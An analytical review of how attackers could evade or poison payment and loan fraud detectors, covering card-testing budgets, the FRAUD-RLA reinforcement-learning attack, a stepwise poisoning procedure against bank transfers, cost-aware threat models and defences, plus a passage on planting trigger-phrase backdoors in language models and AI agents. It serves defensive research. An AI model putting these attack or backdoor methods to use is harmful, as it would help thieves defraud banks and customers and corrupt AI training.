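An attacker can learn less from a declined payment than from an image classifier's label, because the payment may have been declined for reasons unrelated to the fraud model. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fraudster built from Ant International's payment records. The simulation needed a separate component to predict whether each payment would succeed, be rejected as risky or fail for another reason, because the records do not fully show things like account balances. A real thief has the same problem, since a payment declined for lack of funds can look the same at the checkout as one rejected by the fraud model.

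Approvals are ambiguous too. Where the model scores a payment only after authorisation, as in the Fraud Detection Handbook's design, an approval shows only that the payment passed the terminal's checks and the blocking rules. Human review adds another delay. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes an Amazon system that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, within limits such as a maximum number of investigations. If the cut-off moves with the number of free investigators, the same order could pass one day and be held for review another.

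A binary search needs about ten answers to locate a boundary to within a thousandth of the starting range, and one wrong answer makes it miss the boundary. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong for reasons unrelated to the boundary, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Each test also changes the account that the thief is testing. The stolen card in the example has six payments totalling 120 euros in the past week, and the detector is made of three tiny trees. A payment of 240 euros on day 7 brings the seven-day sum to 360 and the count to 7, so it scores −1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.7 and passes. A second, identical payment brings the sum to 600 and scores 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, which raises an alert. Switching to a fresh card avoids this problem, but that card has a different history, and so its own boundary between payments that pass and payments that raise an alert.

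Slow results matter because the model changes during the attack. An attack that takes 50 rounds, with a day's wait for the results of each, lasts 50 days. A detector retrained every two weeks, like the ones in Biarese's simulation, would change three times during that period.

### A card budget

Suppose an attack like those used on image classifiers takes 1,000 queries per target, and each stolen card works for five tests. The thief then needs 200 cards for one target. But the attack searches for the detector's decision boundary around one particular record, and the thief can test that record's card only five times. The other 199 cards have different histories, so the search makes sense only if the boundary is much the same for all of them.

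The number of cards an attacker needs depends heavily on what makes a card unusable. If half of the tests raise a flag, as in many image attacks, and every flag blocks the card, a card lasts two tests on average and the number needed rises to 500. The next table applies both assumptions to the median query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured on ImageNet images.

| Attack | Queries per picture | Cards needed if each survives five tests | Cards needed if every flagged query costs one |
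|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (L∞) | 328 | 66 | 244 |
| HopSkipJump (L2) | 1,752 | 351 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump (L∞) | 3,591 | 719 | 1,789 |
| Boundary Attack (L2) | 4,555 | 911 | 3,843 |

These counts come from images with about 150,000 values, while a thief controls only a handful of transaction fields. A search over one number, such as the amount, needs about ten clean answers, which takes two cards at five tests each. A limited supply of cards therefore makes it hard to copy an image attack, but it is a much weaker obstacle to a thief looking for a simple pattern that works on many cards.

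Debenedetti and colleagues did a similar calculation for a social network. Under Meta's published policy, an account can't post for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, an attacker evading the commercial detector of explicit images would use up about 12 accounts with the researchers' stealthy attack and 25 with the original. The researchers estimated that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

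Unflagged queries still consume an attacker's resources. *Rewriting the Budget* gives the example of X, where an account may post 2,400 times a day. A stealthy attack that sends a million harmless posts to reduce the number of flagged ones would use up the daily limit of about 400 accounts. A card thief, however, gains goods or money from each accepted payment, so the best strategy is to keep submitting frauds that are likely to pass and learn from the results. The image attacks were not designed to do this.

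A search that spreads its tests over many cards may also attract attention. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. RayS, the attack in the table with the fewest flagged queries, makes 244 of them.

### Testing cards by the million

Criminals do run tests on a much larger scale than 200 cards. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) defines enumeration as the automated testing of payment details through online transactions to guess a full account number, security code or expiry date. Stripe, a payment processor, reported that its new rate limiters, which cap how many requests its system processes in a short time, had blocked nearly 40 million such tests in less than a year.

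Most of this testing checks whether a card's details are valid, not where a fraud model's boundary lies. But it shows that a criminal with enough card numbers can automate tests cheaply, so no bank can assume that an attacker is limited to a few. Enumeration also supplies working cards, which would let a criminal run more transactions to learn about a detector.

Payment companies have meanwhile made mass testing harder. In 2025 Stripe said it had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and that a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64%. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) counted 13% more unique enumeration attacks blocked over six months, which could reflect better defences, more attacks or both. Losses are a better guide, and they fell 16% in the second half of 2025 compared with a year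 earlier, according to a Visa figure in Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud*. All these figures come from the companies whose systems they describe.

A thief who learns something by testing a card may also have less time to use the card. Visa (2025) identifies accounts that criminals have exposed through card testing and alerts the banks that issued them, ideally before anyone spends the money.

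He and colleagues used the thieves' trial and error to build a simulated fraudster. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behavior, to real fraud sequences from a dataset of 26.28 million payment events. The reward is a weighted sum of simple features, one of which is 1 when the thief changes cards but keeps the same device straight after a risk rejection. They then added the new sequences the simulated fraudster generated to the detectors' training data.

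In a 30-day live test on part of Ant's traffic, the share of frauds among the top 2% of risk scores rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one detector and from 41.8% to 44.6% for another. The system caught 393 more fraudulent payments, worth $9,738. The gain is modest, but it shows that the defender, as well as the attacker, can learn from a failed test.

One visible form of probing in the data is a series of rapid retries across several cards at a fixed amount, followed by more at a lower amount. This pattern matched 3.95% of fraud sequences and 0.25% of legitimate ones, so it is about 16 times as common among frauds but misses 96% of them. If one sequence in 100 were fraudulent, only about one match in seven would be a fraud. Most fraudsters on this platform apparently either do not probe in this way or do not need to.

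### FRAUD-RLA, an attack that learns while it steals

FRAUD-RLA, which Lunghi and colleagues presented in 2025, is the strongest published attack for working within the card budget. It learns a general way of choosing payments rather than perfecting one record, and it counts every fraud committed while learning. It needs no past transactions, unlike attacks that start with a month of the victim's history.

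Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

where x_c holds the fields the attacker controls, x_k those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card's brand, and x_u those the attacker cannot see. The detector f(x) is 0 if the transaction passes and 1 otherwise. The reward is 1 − f(x), so an accepted fraud earns 1 and a blocked one earns 0.

The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Its policy, the rule that turns what it can see into an action, is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each attempt goes as follows:

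1. The attacker receives a card and sees its known fields, x_k.
2. The network outputs an average value for each controllable field, and a covariance matrix that sets how widely the values vary and which of them move together.
3. The program draws x_c at random from that distribution and submits the payment.
4. It observes whether the payment passed and updates the network.

A second network predicts the reward, and the update depends on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If the prediction was 0.4 and the payment passed, the difference is +0.6, and similar payments become more likely. If the detector blocked the payment, the difference is −0.4, and they become less likely. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much each update can change the policy, so one lucky payment has little effect.

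The random draw balances exploring and exploiting. The distribution starts wide, so the program tries many kinds of payment. As it learns, it can narrow the distribution around those that pass. The covariance matters because fields are related. For example, an amount that is normal in a luxury shop would be odd in a grocery.

### How FRAUD-RLA performed

Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of data and balanced the classes in every dataset. The first came from a simulator of customers and shops. It keeps the meaning of each field, so they could withhold the customer's history, the shop's history or both. The second was a set of real card payments from 2013 whose fields are anonymous combinations, so they assigned the fields at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. The third was a set of artificial problems in which each class is made of clusters of points.

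Each detector combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejected any transaction with a value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. The comparison attack was mimicry, which fits a statistical distribution to genuine transactions and draws fraudulent transactions from it. Mimicry had an advantage because it started with at least 1,000 transactions, while FRAUD-RLA started with none.

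The table gives the average share of frauds that passed in the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, alongside the results for the best version of mimicry.

| Data and fields outside the attacker's control | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, none | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated payments, none | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
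| Simulated payments, both histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated payments, both histories unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real payments, 25% known and 50% unknown | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real payments, 25% known and 50% unknown | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The most realistic case for a thief with a stolen card number is probably the one in which both histories are unknown. In that case, 240 of the first 300 frauds got past the neural network, but only 72 of the first 300 got past the random forest. The attack on the forest hardly improved after that, with about 29% of attempts 1,001 to 4,000 passing. If the thief loses a card with every failure, that is one card for every four successful frauds against the network and about three for every success against the forest.

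Before the attack, the two models performed almost equally well: the forest caught 82% of ordinary simulated frauds and the network 81%. A bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to prefer either, yet the network let through more than three times as many of the learned frauds as the forest. The forest's miss rate under attack was also not far from its ordinary rate of 18%, so FRAUD-RLA gained little against it by learning.

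The network had access to the customer's and the shop's history, which the attacker could neither see nor change. It still let 97% of the frauds through, which suggests that it relied too much on the raw fields. Hidden features therefore protect a detector only to the extent that the model uses them. Lunghi and colleagues say they are now studying detectors trained to prioritize features that an attacker cannot control or know.

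FRAUD-RLA did badly on some of the artificial problems too. In one with 64 features and well-separated classes, when the attacker controlled all the features, mimicry fooled the random forest every time and FRAUD-RLA fooled it 53% of the time. When the attacker couldn't control three quarters of the features, neither attack succeeded against the forest more than 7% of the time, either in that problem or in an easier one with 16 features. The neural network was again far weaker, and FRAUD-RLA succeeded against it 84% to 96% of the time.

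Lunghi and colleagues expect the attack to do well in practice because most features of a real payment are fixed or hidden from the thief. Their results support this for neural networks but only partly for random forests. The best evidence that the attack works against a random forest comes from the real payments, where 64% of frauds passed when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the fields, but those fields are anonymous and no thief can set one directly.

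### What FRAUD-RLA assumes

FRAUD-RLA receives a correct yes or no after every payment. If the rules alone can approve a payment before the model judges it, a thief would be learning from partly wrong rewards. Learning from many payments should tolerate such errors better than a binary search does, though nobody has measured how much they would slow it down. Lunghi and colleagues list delayed feedback among the features still to add, along with categorical fields and limits on how often a thief can commit fraud without raising an alarm.

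The thief also has plenty of cards in the experiment. Each of the 4,000 attempts has new values for the known and unknown fields, as if the thief were using a new card. For a thief with only 300 cards, the relevant results are those in the 300-attempt column, where the forest blocks most frauds in every simulated case.

In the experiments, earlier frauds don't affect later ones, because the hidden history is taken from the dataset. In a real system, hundreds of similar payments to the same shop would change the shop's totals, and the bank's next model would train on the frauds that customers had reported. Lunghi and colleagues argue that an attack could run faster than the detector's updates. That may be right, but a system with rate limits could flag the attack for its speed.

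The researchers used the same settings throughout and did not tune FRAUD-RLA to any dataset or detector, so an attacker who tuned it might do better than these figures suggest. They say the attack is not an immediate threat to any system in use.

### How far secrecy protects a detector

Much of the thief's difficulty comes from not knowing the model. Security engineers distrust this kind of protection. Under their principle of "no security through obscurity", a designer should assume that any secret will eventually leak.

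Evidence from financial data supports the principle, because models can fail badly when attackers can test them without restriction. Zeng and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions, against XGBoost on the anonymous card payments in FraudBench. It reduced the PR-AUC to 0.002, while Square Attack left it at 0.774. The evaluation was partial because the attack takes so much computation, and the attack could alter fields that no thief controls. Still, the safety of a model this fragile depends on attackers having few chances to test it.

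Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker could in principle obtain any piece of information, for example by deceiving an employee, but they argue that such thefts are unlikely to scale. They assume that the attacker knows how the bank computes its features but doesn't have the model's trained weights, which change over time, or the transaction history of each card. Reading that history requires infecting the customer's device, which is much harder than stealing a card number. They also cite earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore a cardholder's habits before the first fraud.

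The argument is stronger for card histories than for the model. A thief has to steal a new history for each card, while one stolen copy of the model works against every customer until the bank replaces it. Retraining limits the damage, but perhaps not by much. Carminati and colleagues' attackers did about as well with old data as with the bank's own, so an outdated copy of the model would probably still be useful.

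### What outsiders can reach in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI systems and asked what outsiders could access. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but could not access the training data or the model. In 25.1%, they had no access. White-box evasion attacks were possible on 4.1% of the systems, and black-box ones on 34.6%.

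The number of queries was the larger mismatch with research. The "Attack methods" column shows how many published black-box evasion attacks need each number of queries.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents | Attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

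Most published attack methods need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but companies tend to allow either almost none or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues recommend research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. Even FRAUD-RLA's first 300 attempts exceed that number.

The survey offers limited reassurance to a bank. Only 4.8% of the respondents, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance. Respondents could report only the channels they knew about, so the true exposure may be higher. The amount of access a company gave was not significantly linked to its staff's knowledge of security, which suggests that many limits on access exist for other reasons and could disappear if the product changes.

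Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker who prepares an attack on a surrogate model sends the target no queries during preparation and so raises no flags, though the attack succeeds less often. However, training the surrogate takes labelled data. Labelled card payments are hard for an outsider to find, and collecting labels from the target's own answers again risks flagged queries.

### One slow answer per loan application

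A loan applicant can learn much less by testing. Each application produces one decision, perhaps after days of checks, and is tied to a named person whose earlier applications the lender can look up. At one application a month, a search of 1,000 queries would take 83 years. Stating different incomes on two applications also gives the lender evidence against the applicant. The same is true of insurance claims.

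An organised group could pool the answers from many applicants, but each answer would apply to a different credit record, and a refusal might come from a member of staff who doubted a document. If a lender offers instant online quotes without checking who is asking or whether the stated income is true, however, an attacker could change the income and see the new result within a second, much as an image attacker can repeatedly alter an image and check the classifier's response.

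A credit applicant who can't test a lender's model repeatedly may be able to practice on a surrogate instead. An outsider can train one on Lending Club's public loan records without contacting any lender. The applicant may therefore have a well-practiced guess about the lender's model but only one chance to use it, while a card thief can make many attempts but has little to practice on beforehand.

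## Poisoning a fraud detector that retrains on its own transactions

A thief who learns little from testing a fraud detector may still be able to change it. Banks retrain their models on recent transactions, including frauds that nobody noticed. Each of these frauds earns the thief money immediately, and the next version of the model may learn from it that similar payments are genuine.

### The case that a bank is hard to poison

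Image poisoners can upload pictures to the web or buy domains that host pictures. Lunghi and colleagues, whose 2023 survey has a co-author at the payment company Worldline, argued that outsiders generally can't reach a bank's training set. They added that a bank processes so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would find it extremely hard to add enough of their own to poison the detector. They therefore set poisoning aside and concentrated on evasion. The bank also labels the transactions itself, using investigators' verdicts and customers' complaints, whereas in many image attacks the attacker chooses the labels.

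Payment volume makes a 1% poisoning rate hard to reach. The gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 poisoned 1% of 50,000 pictures, or 500. Suppose a payment company trains on 90 days of data at 10 million payments a day. It has 900 million records, and 1% of them is 9 million. To reach that share, a gang would have to get 100,000 fraudulent payments a day past the detector for three months. A gang that could do that would not need poisoning, because it could already evade the detector.

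An attacker who controls the labels can also do a lot of damage. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88% to 47%. An attacker who can rewrite whole records may need to poison even fewer of them. In *CatBack* (2025), a backdoor attack on tabular data, poisoning 1% of one training set made XGBoost assign the attacker's chosen label to at least 98.5% of records with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary records was about 85%.

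Usually only an insider or a supplier has that kind of access, for example when a company trains a model on somebody else's data. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes backdoors in models of bank transactions, but the attacker has to tamper with the model's weights or design. A bank that trains its own models on its own records can largely prevent such access. It can't stop fraudsters from submitting transactions, though, and every transaction ends up with some label.

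### How many poisoned records it takes

The volume argument depends on the assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested that assumption on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model from scratch on an amount of text suited to its size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

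A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 likewise had little effect on the attack.

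The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the task. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of planting hidden actions in AI agents, reports 161 training runs on one small model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more.

If 250 records were enough to poison a payment model, an attacker would need fewer than three a day over 90 days, and a high volume of transactions would not protect the model. But a large detector probably already trains on far more than 250 mislabelled frauds. At the 0.17% fraud rate of the public card dataset, 900 million payments would include about 1.5 million frauds. If only 1% of them escaped both the detector and the cardholder, about 15,000 would be labelled genuine in the training set. Those frauds have little in common, whereas the 250 documents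 all taught the model the same response to the same phrase.

A thief would have trouble producing records that consistent. The language-model attacker wrote both the trigger and the response, but a thief does not choose the label. A payment also has no space for a phrase that never occurs elsewhere. The thief would have to find a rare combination of fields and repeat it in every later fraud, which would help investigators connect the frauds. Payments from the thief's own accounts would enter the data with a correct label, as clean-label pictures do, but a payment that looks ordinary changes the model little because the model already passes it.

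The type of model may matter too. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation, for a single artificial neuron, of why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the trigger strength an attacker needs is proportional to π^(−1/2) for a model that does not learn its own features and to π^(−1/4) for one that does. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the attacker needs a trigger 100 times as strong against the first model and 10 times as strong against the second. The calculation does not cover tree models such as XGBoost, which work with the fields they receive. Ant International's payment transformer, with about 7 billion parameters, is much closer to the language models in the experiment, so its owner has more reason to doubt that a large volume of data is enough protection.

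The closest test on financial records comes from Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, several of whom work at the German insurer Debeka. They added records with a chosen pattern and a false label to two insurance datasets, and trained a neural network and a boosted tree model on each. The results differed widely:

- **Health insurance.** The models predicted customers' claims from 11,123 training records. One added record halved the prediction for an identical customer.
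- **Vehicle-claim fraud.** The models looked for fraud, using 12,335 training records. In most cases the attacker had to add at least 200 copies of a record, or 1.6% of the training set, before the model passed even that exact record. The best pattern used a car brand that appeared only three times in the data, and it fooled the neural network on the copied record after 40 copies.

Removing duplicates would stop an attack that relies on copies. When the researchers varied the other fields so that the added fraud records differed, the tree model barely changed, even after 1,000 additions. A much more complex tree model was far easier to poison. The researchers did not vary the size of the clean training set, so their results don't establish whether the number of poisoned records or their share matters more. They note that getting the records into the training set is probably the attacker's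 biggest obstacle, though a dishonest broker or a single local branch might manage it.

The constant-number finding therefore weakens the volume argument, but it doesn't show that outsiders can plant a backdoor in a payment detector. A thief may not need a backdoor, because gradually training the model to accept larger thefts would be enough.

### How a missed fraud becomes a training example

A transaction that passes the detector counts as genuine until somebody reports it. Suppose 100 frauds a day pass and customers take ten days to report them. Whenever the bank retrains on all its data, about 1,000 recent frauds are still labelled genuine. By the following month the bank has corrected those labels, but about 1,000 newer frauds are mislabelled.

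The bank can avoid most of these errors by leaving the last ten days out of the training set. The model is then ten days behind customers' habits and fraudsters' methods, and the faster these change, the more accuracy it loses. Waiting doesn't help with frauds that nobody ever reports.

Drift also gives a patient thief cover. A detector that adapts to a customer who has begun to spend more will also adapt to a thief who raises the amounts gradually. Many systems give recent transactions more weight for the same reason. One common form multiplies each transaction by

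w = e^(−t/k)

where t is its age and k sets how fast old data fades. With k at half a year and a 90-day training set, a payment made today counts for about 1.3 average ones. With k at two weeks, it counts for about 6.4. Neither is enough to rescue an attacker who needs 9 million records. Fast fading also makes the model forget poison sooner, so the thief has to keep supplying it. In the language-model experiments, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor as well.

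A large volume of transactions across the bank does not protect an individual customer's history. Suppose a customer made 11 transfers in the past month, averaging €200, and a thief sends €500 from the account to an accomplice. If the detector lets the transfer through, it makes up 8% of the customer's 12 transfers, however many other customers the bank has, and raises the average to €225. A second transfer of €500 now looks less unusual, and if it goes to the same accomplice, the recipient is no longer new. This happens as soon as the system updates its aggregated features, without any retraining.

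### Thirty victims over eight weeks

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, carried out what they believe was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used transfers from an Italian bank and the same kind of surrogate as the earlier evasion study by Carminati, who is also a co-author here. The attacker follows these steps:

1. Infect a customer's computer, read their past transfers and gain the ability to send new ones.
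2. Propose transfers at times that fit the customer's habits, with amounts based on the average and spread of their past transfers.
3. Score the transfers with an XGBoost surrogate trained on older data. If the surrogate rejects one, lower the amount and try again, until the amount is too small to be worth stealing.
4. Submit the transfers that the surrogate accepts. If the bank flags one, it blocks the account and the attacker loses that victim.
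5. Wait for the bank to retrain on the transfers that passed, then start again with larger amounts and more transfers.

The attacker controls the amount, time and number of transfers but cannot influence the labels. Three plans limit how quickly the amounts can rise. The conservative plan allows an increase of at most €2,500, the greedy plan at most €5,000, and the medium plan's limit is in between.

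The researchers attacked six detectors, which retrained every week or every two weeks and weighted recent transactions more heavily. Each simulation lasted eight weeks and had 30 victims, and the results are averages of three simulations. The black-box attacker knew only the victims' transfers. The grey-box attacker also knew the detector's features and its retraining schedule, and the white-box attacker knew everything.

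The table gives the results of the greedy plan against detectors that retrained every two weeks. The last column is for the white-box attacker and the others are for the black-box attacker.

| Detector | Stolen | Victims protected | Median days before detection | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | 10.3 | €347,093 |
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | 10.0 | €279,612 |
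| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | 9.7 | €468,046 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | 4.0 | €871,092 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | 5.4 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | 4.5 | €1,029,231 |

Across all the black-box and grey-box tests, Paladini and colleagues report that the detector caught attacks on 55% to 91% of victims, although the lowest figure in the detailed results is 53%. The average total stolen from all 30 victims over the eight weeks ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, or about €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. These figures include victims whom the detector never protected. The white-box attacker always escaped detection.

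The surrogate rejected about nine in ten of the transfers that the attacker proposed. The bank's detector passed between 49% and 83% of those the attacker then submitted. As in the evasion study, knowing the features did not consistently help the attacker. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made no substantial difference, except when a white-box attacker faced the neural network. In that case, weekly retraining nearly doubled the amount stolen, to between €728,843 and €913,697.

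### The model or the customer's history

The published poisoning rates correspond to about 55 to 114 accepted frauds per black-box or grey-box attack, among roughly 476,000 transactions. That is at most 0.024% of the data, and at a bank with 900 million records the same frauds would make up only about one record in eight million. So few records seem unlikely to have much effect on a model that serves 58,500 customers.

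The thefts still grew by between 21% and 128% a week. Part of the growth must come from the attack plan, which raises the amount each time, and part probably comes from the victims' histories, which include every fraud that passed. The experiments do not include a detector that never retrains, so we can't tell how much the poisoned model added. The result for the neural network under weekly retraining suggests that the poisoned model sometimes adds to the growth, but more frequent retraining also gives the attacker more chances to raise the amounts.

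A bank can clean its training data or retrain less often if the problem is in the model. But a clean model will not help much if the problem is in the customers' histories. The bank then has to prevent unconfirmed transfers from changing what counts as normal for a customer.

### Training on disguised transfers

Paladini and colleagues also proposed a defence. An attacker can copy a customer's usual amounts and times, but has to send the money to a different account, often over a different connection. The bank therefore takes random genuine transfers before each retraining and changes details such as the recipient, country and connection, but not the amount or time. In one example, the researchers turned a real transfer of €3,100 to an Italian account into a fraud for the same amount, at the same second, to a Spanish account. The bank recalculates the aggregated features, keeps the altered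 transfers that its current model misses, labels them as fraud and retrains the model.

The table shows how much this changed the amount stolen, averaged over the three plans.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% |
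| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | −6% | −56% | −24% |

The defence worked mostly by stopping the first fraud, and was much less effective once one had passed. With the greedy plan and a black-box attacker, the median time to detection for XGBoost fell from 9.7 days to 2.8, and the attacker stole nothing. Against the support vector machine, the surviving attacks grew faster than they did without the defence, though they stole far less in total. The active-learning system benefited least, and in one test the theft rose by 32%.

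The defence raised the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine transfers would then flag 5.7% to 9.1% of them.

Two standard defences did not help. Filters for unusual training examples brought no consistent benefit, because the frauds imitate the customer and so don't look unusual. After adversarial training with FGSM, the single-step image attack, black-box attackers stole 13% more on average from the neural network. FGSM makes small shifts in the computed features, which are probably very different from the shifts that a real transfer produces.

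### Invented frauds and silent customers

Most of the frauds in these experiments are synthetic, with at most 627 real ones among the roughly 4,850 in the bank's dataset. Banking experts validated the procedure that generated the rest, but the bank's detector and the attacker's surrogate both learned from its output. The two models therefore probably agree more than they would in a real attack, which makes the attack look stronger. Both datasets also came from the same bank.

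Other conditions in the simulation make the bank look stronger than it would be in practice. Before the attack, the detectors caught 90% to 94% of the test frauds, which may be easier to recognise than real ones. They also wrongly flagged 4.4% to 9.4% of genuine transfers. The analysts in Carminati's earlier study could check only 1% to 5% of transactions, so a bank like theirs would have to raise its alert threshold and miss more frauds. The simulation also blocks an account after a single alert, which assumes that the bank acts on every alert.

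The most important assumption is that victims never complain. In the simulation, only the detector can protect a customer, so a missed fraud keeps its wrong label for the full eight weeks. Malicious software can hide a transfer from the customer's screen for a time, but probably not for two months in every case. Timing matters because the thefts start small. In the greedy black-box attacks on four of the six detectors, the amount stolen roughly doubled every week. If it doubled exactly, the first two weeks would yield about 1% of the eight-week total, so a customer who checked their balance every fortnight would stop nearly all of the theft, even if the detector never raised an alert.

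The same question applies to the larger thefts in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis at the same Milan university. To improve on Monti's original version of the attack, Ventura combined several models into one surrogate, let the attacker change more fields and attacked eight detectors. In the grey-box setting, the detectors caught between 0% and 50% of attacks, compared with more than 58% in Monti's version. Raising the transfer amounts worked better than raising the number of transfers, especially when the bank retrained every two weeks.

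Ventura's attacker, with full knowledge of the detector and a conservative plan, stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers to Italian accounts. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000. The domestic thefts averaged between €65,000 and €167,000 for each of the 15 victims. Few customers would have that much in an account and not notice for eight weeks that it was gone.

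The earlier eight-week simulation of image-style attacks on bank transfers was also a poisoning attack, because every accepted transfer entered the next training set. These results come from the same research group and rely on largely the same method, so they do not confirm one another independently. Another bank could test the main point cheaply by replaying its own past transactions through two detectors, one that retrains and one that does not, and correcting each fraud's label on the date the customer reported it.

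## What an attack earns and what a defence costs

Paladini and colleagues' simulated attacker abandoned a transfer once the amount that would get past the surrogate was too small to be worth stealing. Most of the attacks described so far leave out that calculation. Their budgets limit changes measured in brightness levels or standard deviations, and a fraud of 5 euros counts as much as one of 5,000.

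*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) measures an attacker's changes to a record in money instead of distance. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, even though nobody can say whether it is a small change to a payment record.

### Pricing a change to a record

Each field i has a cost cᵢ for changing it from one value to another, and the total cost is the sum over the fields:

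c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

In the cost-bounded threat model, the attacker looks for any feasible record x′ that the model misclassifies, where the cost c(x, x′) of changing x into x′ is at most ε. The budget ε is now a sum of money and is the same for every record.

The gain-minus-cost model adds g(x′), the amount the attacker receives if the attack works. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum τ:

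g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

If the attacker cannot change the gain, this is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so every record has its own budget.

For the online payments in the IEEE-CIS dataset, Kireev and colleagues set the attacker's gain equal to the payment amount. They priced a change of device type at $0.10, because software can fake it, and a new email domain at $0.20. They priced a different type of payment card at $20, roughly the price on US darknet markets at the time.

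Suppose a detector blocks two payments, one of $480 and one of $15, but would pass either if the thief used a different type of card, which costs $20 per payment. A thief with a fixed budget of $10 per payment can disguise neither. With $30 per payment, the thief can disguise both but loses $5 on the smaller one. A thief who wants at least $50 of profit from each payment can spend up to $430 on the large one and will not attempt the small one. Melo and colleagues' price list sets the cost of changing everything at 100, so a bank can use it to compare the cost of one change with another, but not with the amount of the payment.

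Kireev and colleagues found the changes with a greedy search, which repeatedly makes the change that most improves the model's score per dollar. If a new device costs $0.10 and raises the probability of "genuine" by 0.05, and a new card costs $20 and raises it by 0.40, the search tries the device first, because it gains 0.5 per dollar and the card only 0.02.

### What the priced attacks earned

On IEEE-CIS the attacker could change only the device, the email domain and the card type. On average across a logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network TabNet, the attack succeeded on 45% of correctly classified transactions with a $10 budget and on 57% with a $30 budget. A new card costs more than $10, so the attacks that succeeded on the smaller budget changed only the device, the email domain or both, and cost at most 30 cents each.

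The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most vulnerable, and the attack worked on nearly all of its test transactions. The logistic regression was far more robust, but it was only 62% accurate before the attack.

These profits assume that the attacker can send the model any record and read its score for free. The search may need thousands of scores, and at $20 a card and five tests per card, 1,000 tests would cost a thief $4,000, or 32 times the best average profit. The attack is then profitable only if the thief can reuse what they learned from the tests or practise on a surrogate model.

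Kireev and colleagues also attacked models of home-loan applications, assuming that an applicant could alter 28 of 33 fields. They set the applicant's costs at $1 for each extra dollar of stated income, $100 to transfer a car to another owner for a while and $1,000 for a fake diploma. Average profits were between $400,000 and $600,000, but this counts the whole loan as gain, which makes sense only for an applicant who never intends to repay.

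The threat model also affected which defence worked. Adversarial training against one fixed budget gave the home-loan models little protection from a profit-seeking attacker, and with some settings it increased the attacker's profit. Training with a separate budget for each record worked better. Even when it allowed profits of up to $1 million, it cut the attack's success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

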